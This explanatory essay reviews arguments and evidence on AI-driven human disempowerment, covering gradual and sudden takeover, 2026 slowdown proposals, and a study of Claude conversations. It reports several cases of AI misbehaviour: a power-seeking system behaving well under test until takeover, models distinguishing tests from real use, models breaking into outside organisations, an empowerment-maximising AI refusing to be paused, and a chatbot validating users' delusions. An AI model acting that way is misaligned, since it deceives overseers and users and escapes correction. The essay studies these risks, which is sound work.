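In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks that the gradual scenarios leave out politics. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People in these scenarios lose their influence without resisting, whereas real people form movements and unions, and sometimes riot.

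Past resistance to new technology supports Jedlička's argument. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions are so different.

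He calls one possible turning point a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of very advanced AI causes an upheaval large enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology exists. Predicting disempowerment could then frighten people into preventing it.

Jedlička overstates his case when he says the scenario has no braking forces, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest. They argue that these forces will weaken as AI replaces people, because a strike matters less when nobody needs the strikers' labor, and a government with automated surveillance can stop a protest before it grows.

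The historical examples also support the argument that separate hand-overs could add up to disempowerment more than they may seem to. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed writers. The farm workers lost in the short run, and the government transported hundreds of them to Australia. But the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, apparently because voters feared revolution. In both cases resistance worked because people could still make trouble for those in power, an ability that AI could take away.

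The outcome may therefore depend on timing, since people will resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them, but the harm may be hardest to see then. Jedlička concedes that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they usually have.

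It is also risky to expect another part of society to step in. Kulveit reports in *Shell Games and Flinches* that people who hear about lost wages often answer that the state will redistribute money. When he raises doubts about the state, they appeal to culture and democracy, and when he raises doubts about those, they return to the economy. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but they can't all be right if the same change weakens all these safeguards.

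This doesn't prove that the safeguards would fail together. The links between economy, state and culture can carry corrections as well as damage. Tobacco companies used their profits to influence politicians and public opinion for decades, but scientists and campaigners eventually turned the public against smoking, and governments restricted it. Kulveit and colleagues say that these links are neutral towards human values. If so, the links give no particular reason to expect the damage to outweigh the corrections.

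### The 2026 calls to slow down

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether people will notice the danger and act together. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

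Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This gives Jedlička's view some support, because the people with the most to gain from AI were among those asking for limits. However, his paper also predicts that workers in the industry would tend to defend it. Their request also fits the competition game, in which each company wants a limit that binds its rivals but loses out if it slows down alone.

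People have noticed the problem but not yet solved it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is understandable, since large companies can afford to meet requirements that might ruin a small competitor. But it also means that a company can be distrusted for warning about its own product. No such law appears to have passed by early December, and an American law wouldn't bind companies in China.

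A few months is too short to conclude that coordination has failed. The proposals would also control only how quickly companies build stronger models, not what people hand over to existing ones. A ministry could replace all of its caseworkers during a 90-day wait. The delay would help mainly by giving governments and voters more time to decide which decisions should stay with people.

### The sudden route

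People could also lose control quickly to an AI system that pursues its own aims. Christiano explained how developers might create one by accident. Training favours systems that perform well on tests, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that do. Developers therefore can't easily distinguish it from a system that only aims to help. It might behave perfectly until people could no longer recover if it turned against them.

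In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control. They also said that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Later that year, it became known that Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations. The company saw recklessness in the break-ins but no hidden aims.

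A sudden takeover would be easier if people had already delegated authority to automated systems. A system that already runs a ministry's payments only has to change who gets paid, while one in a sandbox has to break out, find money and gain access to something important. Fewer people would be in a position to notice the takeover or refuse to go along with it, and if the staff who used to do the work had left, switching the system off might stop the payments altogether.

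Widespread use of the same model adds another risk. Suppose ten agencies use unrelated systems, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten agencies use one model with a hidden flaw, that chance could be close to 1%. Christiano thought that a takeover was most likely to begin during a war, cyberattack or natural disaster, when one failure could set off others.

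Disempowerment might also happen without any visible disaster. Christiano imagined military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out. They would discover only then that their authority was merely formal.

A human leader could exploit the same weakness. In 1991 the plotters in Moscow needed soldiers who would obey them, but a future plotter might need only control of the software. Kulveit therefore argues in *Shell Games and Flinches* that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. The slow process could do its damage before it had run its full course, by making it easier for a person or a machine to seize power.

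Davidson considers these sudden dangers both more plausible and more urgent. People can study a gradual loss as it happens and respond with better knowledge and better AI, whereas a coup may leave no chance to respond. That is a sensible reason to work on coups and power-seeking AI first, but a weaker reason to postpone everything else, because institutions become more dependent on AI in the meantime and some measures help against both dangers. For example, an army that requires human consent at several points is harder for anyone to take over.

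### Which premises have evidence

There is fair historical evidence that being needed has helped people gain influence when they could withhold their work. There is also direct evidence that AI can replace people in some kinds of work, such as coding, but the claim that it will replace them in most work is a forecast. Restrepo's model describes what would follow if AI did so, but it can't be used to predict whether this will happen.

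The evidence that governments neglect people they don't need is mixed, as oil states show. When people lose influence over the economy, they sometimes lose influence over politics too. Corrections also sometimes spread from the economy to politics, and nobody has shown which effect would be stronger in an automated society.

The weakest step is the last one, from a widespread loss of influence to a permanent loss for everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates the two. Delegation alone does not show that disempowerment would be permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanence has to explain how all of these would disappear, and why the most powerful people, who would have the best advice and the most to lose, would fail to save even themselves. Competition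 and self-deception might explain this, but that is still speculation.

Kulveit criticises economists for building forecasts on many uncertain assumptions. If an analysis depends on ten assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6%. The same arithmetic applies to his own argument. Five independent premises with a 70% chance each would have about a 17% chance of all being true. The true figure could be well above that because the premises aren't independent. An economy that no longer needs workers, for instance, makes several of the others more likely. These percentages are only illustrations, but a 17% chance of permanently losing control of civilisation would be alarming.

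Most people could lose much of their influence to a small number of owners and officials, even if those few stayed firmly in control of their machines. The case for this danger is considerably stronger than the case that all of humanity would lose its influence forever, because it requires fewer assumptions.

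## How a loss of human influence could be measured

Figures on how much people use AI are easy to collect, but they don't measure who is in control. A programmer may give an assistant hundreds of small tasks a day and still make every important decision about her software. Someone else may use the same assistant once in a year, to ask whether to leave his wife, and do what it recommends. The programmer accounts for nearly all of the usage, but only the husband has let a machine make an important decision for him. Data on how long AI agents work alone have a similar weakness.

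Testing the gradual disempowerment argument therefore requires other measures. Researchers have made more progress with individuals than with whole societies, partly because conversations with AI leave records.

### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They couldn't directly observe disempowerment as they define it, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values.

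To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe, as did a user's handing over of many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximately these rates:

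| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Values** | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions** | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The ranking also depends on the severity level, since potential to distort actions was the rarest kind at the severe level and the most common at the other two levels.

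The potential for disempowerment varied greatly with the subject of the conversation. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for around 40% of all conversations, so a study that looked only at the most common use of Claude would have found little of this potential. In the worst personal conversations, Claude told users they were right to think that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, or wrote their romantic messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to the answers.

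The exact rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it. Small errors also matter a lot when counting rare cases. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 50 false cases per 100,000 conversations. It found only 76 per 100,000 for beliefs. The difference between subjects is more reliable because it is so large.

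### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse.

Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have followed Claude's advice against their own values or judgement. This is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

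Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may not reflect a change in ordinary use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have such potential and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the complaints disappear, and 50 conversations with disempowerment potential make up 8.3% of the remaining 600 instead of 5% of 1,000.

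### From potential to harm, and from one person to many

Disempowerment potential can exist without harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about their illness. The doctor could misuse that position, but most patients are better off with a doctor.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written and the user had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The first figure is roughly a tenth of the share of conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, and the second is roughly a fiftieth of the share with at least moderate potential to distort actions. The true numbers may be higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that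 its advice harmed them. Some of the signs may also overstate the harm, since a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may not act on what they were told.

Even an accurate count of harmed individuals wouldn't establish that society had lost influence. Suppose AI advice changes the votes of 1% of 10 million voters. If half move in each direction, the result stays the same. If all move in the same direction, one side gains 100,000 votes and the other may lose 100,000. The study counts distortions but not their direction, so its count would be the same in both cases.

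Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that individual disempowerment could become collective. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, even if what they produce no longer reflects their own values. More and more of the economy and culture would then express values that nobody chose. Testing this hypothesis would require data on what people produce with AI.

### Indicators for a whole society

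Labour's share of income is the part paid to workers, and most of the rest goes to owners. In the US business sector outside farming, it was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimated the worldwide share at 52.4% in 2024. If AI were making workers unnecessary, the share should keep falling, fall fastest in the industries that use the most AI, and fail to recover when the economy booms.

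However, much of the decline in labour's share of American income happened in the 2000s, long before modern AI. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, any of which could lower it again. The share can also stay the same while most workers lose out. If a firm replaces ten clerks who earn 50,000 each with software and one engineer who earns 500,000, labour's share doesn't change. Tracking the share of all income, including dividends, that goes to the poorer half of households would help.

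The share of important public decisions made without a human would measure delegation more directly, but no government appears to publish it. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024, but readers can't tell from a list of systems how many decisions each one makes. If the disempowerment hypothesis is true, the share of decisions made without a human should rise even for those that people want humans to keep making, such as whether to take a child into care.

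The share of decisions made without a human would be a misleading measure of lost human influence. An agency that sends a million automatic tax notices and makes a thousand decisions about children by hand already makes 99.9% of its decisions without a human, so automating the decisions about children would raise the share by only 0.1 percentage points. The share could also rise because an agency automated more harmless paperwork, or stay low even if officials sign whatever the software recommends.

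An experiment could detect rubber-stamping better than an override rate. Suppose 98% of decisions match the software's recommendation when officials see it, and 80% match when other officials decide similar cases without seeing it. Seeing the recommendation then changes about 18% of decisions, even though a human signs all of them. The experiment wouldn't show whether those changes were improvements.

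Success at withdrawing automated systems is better evidence about the future. Researchers could measure the time between a court, minister or manager deciding to stop using a system and the work running acceptably without it. If societies are losing the ability to stop using these systems, withdrawals should take longer and fail more often. The measurement has to start at the decision to stop, because a government may choose to keep a system it could easily end, as Australia did with Robodebt.

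The success rate can also rise while withdrawal becomes harder. Suppose ten agencies try to withdraw a system and nine succeed. Later, only the five with the easiest task try, and all five succeed. The success rate has risen from 90% to 100% because the other five didn't try. Regular drills at randomly chosen agencies would at least avoid counting only those that expect to succeed. A slow withdrawal may not indicate a loss of human influence, for example if the software does useful work that no human ever did.

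Political scientists measure how responsive policy is to voters by comparing opinion surveys with what governments later do. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens' views had almost no effect after accounting for the views of rich people and the positions of interest groups. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals, and that the rich got their way only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. Researchers using this method to test whether AI reduces voters' influence would therefore start from a disputed estimate of that influence.

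If humanity as a whole were losing influence, policy should eventually stop following anyone's views, including those of the rich. If policy kept following the views of the rich but no one else's, power would be concentrating in fewer hands, as Tom Davidson expects. Of these four indicators, responsiveness therefore best distinguishes the two dangers. But legislative deadlock or heavier lobbying could also weaken the link between opinion and policy. AI could also strengthen the link by persuading people to want whatever their government already does, so researchers would have to check whether opinion or policy changed first.

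### A formula for human power

Labour income and votes are only some of the things that let people get what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power more generally, as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. In simplified form, a person's power is

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*.

Here *V*(*g*) is the probability that she would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it, given her limited knowledge and how other people behave. The formula sums over all the goals she might have, whether or not she has them now. Setting *ζ* above 1 gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably. If *ζ* is 2, two goals that she is certain to achieve contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50% chance contribute 1 in total.

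Suppose a town can choose between two transport systems, and a resident might want to go to any of four places. Buses would give her a 90% chance of reaching each place. Self-driving cars would always take her where the software predicts she wants to go, and would give her only a 10% chance of reaching each of the other three. If *ζ* is 2, her power is log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.7, with the buses and log₂(1 + 3 × 0.01), or about 0.04, with the cars.

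If the software's prediction is right, the cars serve her slightly better, but she has still lost nearly all of her power because she could hardly go anywhere else if she changed her mind. A passenger satisfaction survey would not measure that loss.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a measure of humanity's power from the power of individuals. It combines a person's chances of achieving each goal into individual power, then combines individuals' power into the power of the whole population at one moment, and finally combines those moments over the future. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to the people with the least power, so a society can't make up for a powerless majority by giving more power to a powerful few.

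The formula is hard to apply to a real country. Someone has to list the possible goals, and splitting one goal into two similar ones makes a person look more powerful. Someone also has to estimate what would happen if people pursued goals they have never tried to achieve. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI systems, and their experiment took place in a gridworld, a very simple simulated environment.

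They also warn that an AI given this objective might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it if it calculated that doing so would increase human power overall. A faulty model of the world could also lead it to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

### Low influence now and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. It uses separate quantities because people can have little influence today but a good chance of regaining it, or a lot of influence that they are about to lose for good. The paper doesn't estimate either quantity.

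Suppose the people of two countries have equally little influence today. In the first country, the government still needs workers and soldiers, and people have a 30% chance of regaining control in any decade. In the second, machines do nearly all of the work and policing, and the chance is 2%. Over 50 years, people have an 83% chance of regaining control in the first country and a 10% chance in the second. Labour's share of income or the responsiveness of policy might at first be similar in both countries if the first had a dictator who paid workers badly.

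Drills and attempts to withdraw automated systems provide some evidence about how likely people are to regain influence, but only for particular systems. Even a long record of failure wouldn't prove that the loss is permanent, since people who had failed for 50 years might still succeed later.

### What 272 experts thought

Researchers sometimes ask experts when there is little to observe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and took place between September and November 2025.

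One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covered people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people might feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape their lives. The experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

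The five risks that the experts rated most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Loss of human agency was not among them. With practical measures in place, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its average was roughly between 5% and 10%. It also wasn't among the five most common answers when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

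The experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. On loss of agency, their comments suggest that they also had different harms in mind, so an average of their answers would combine opinions about different events. One put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new measures and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm, the level below catastrophic, and was thinking of suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. A third worried that society would come to depend on millions of AI agents that nobody could switch off.

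These numbers are all opinions. Saeri and colleagues point out that the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Other features of the study may have lowered the rating for loss of agency, since it is easier to imagine a million deaths from a weapon than from a slow decline in influence, and someone who expects humanity to lose control over 50 years could still predict little harm by 2030.

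The experts were more worried about the centralisation of power. They estimated an 18% chance that it would lead to catastrophe without new measures (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with them. This only loosely fits the view that a few people gaining power is a more likely danger than everyone losing it, because different groups of experts rated the two risks and an AI-assisted dictatorship could count as either.
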